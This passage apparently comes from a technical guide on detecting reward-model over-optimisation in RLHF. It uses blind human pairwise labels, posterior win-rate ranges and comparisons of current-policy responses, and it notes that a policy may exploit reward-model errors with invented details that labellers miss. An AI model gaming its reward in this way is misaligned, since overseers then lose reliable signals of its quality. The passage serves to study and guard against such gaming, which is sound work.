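Human labels on the optimised policy's responses can reveal this failure. At several points during training, a developer collects one response from the starting policy and one from the current policy for each held-out prompt. People compare each pair without knowing which is which, and the developer checks their choices against the reward model's predictions.

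The predicted win rate should come with a range, because an error in the head affects every pair in the same way. To get this range, the developer can draw many heads from the posterior and compute the average predicted win rate under each. If the new responses are all two units more direct than the old ones, the 95% range is 45% to 97% for the head fitted to 16 comparisons and 88% to 92% for the one fitted to 1,600.

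If people prefer the new responses in 58% of 300 pairs, the sampling error is about 3 points. This win rate is consistent with the first head's prediction but not with that of the second, whose posterior is far too narrow for these responses. If the reward model's score has also risen since the last checkpoint while the human win rate has fallen, the policy has probably begun to over-optimise.

Comparisons between two responses from the current policy are also useful, because they show whether the reward model can still rank what the policy now writes. In the SignCert-PO experiments, the reward model's accuracy on these pairs fell towards 50% under Dr.GRPO and stayed near 60% under SignCert-PO. A stronger model judged the pairs in those experiments, but people can judge them too.

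The posterior variance can't replace these labels once it is part of the objective. AdvPO is designed to keep the uncertainty of the policy's responses stable, so a steady value shows only that the penalty is working on the directions it measures. Labellers also need enough time, and sometimes specialist knowledge, to check the responses. If they can't spot the invented details either, their votes will agree with the reward model.

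When the labels reveal a failure, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and add the new comparisons to the training data. Refitting the head may be enough if the embedding separates the good responses from the bad. If it doesn't, the backbone needs retraining, because otherwise the next policy can exploit the same error.
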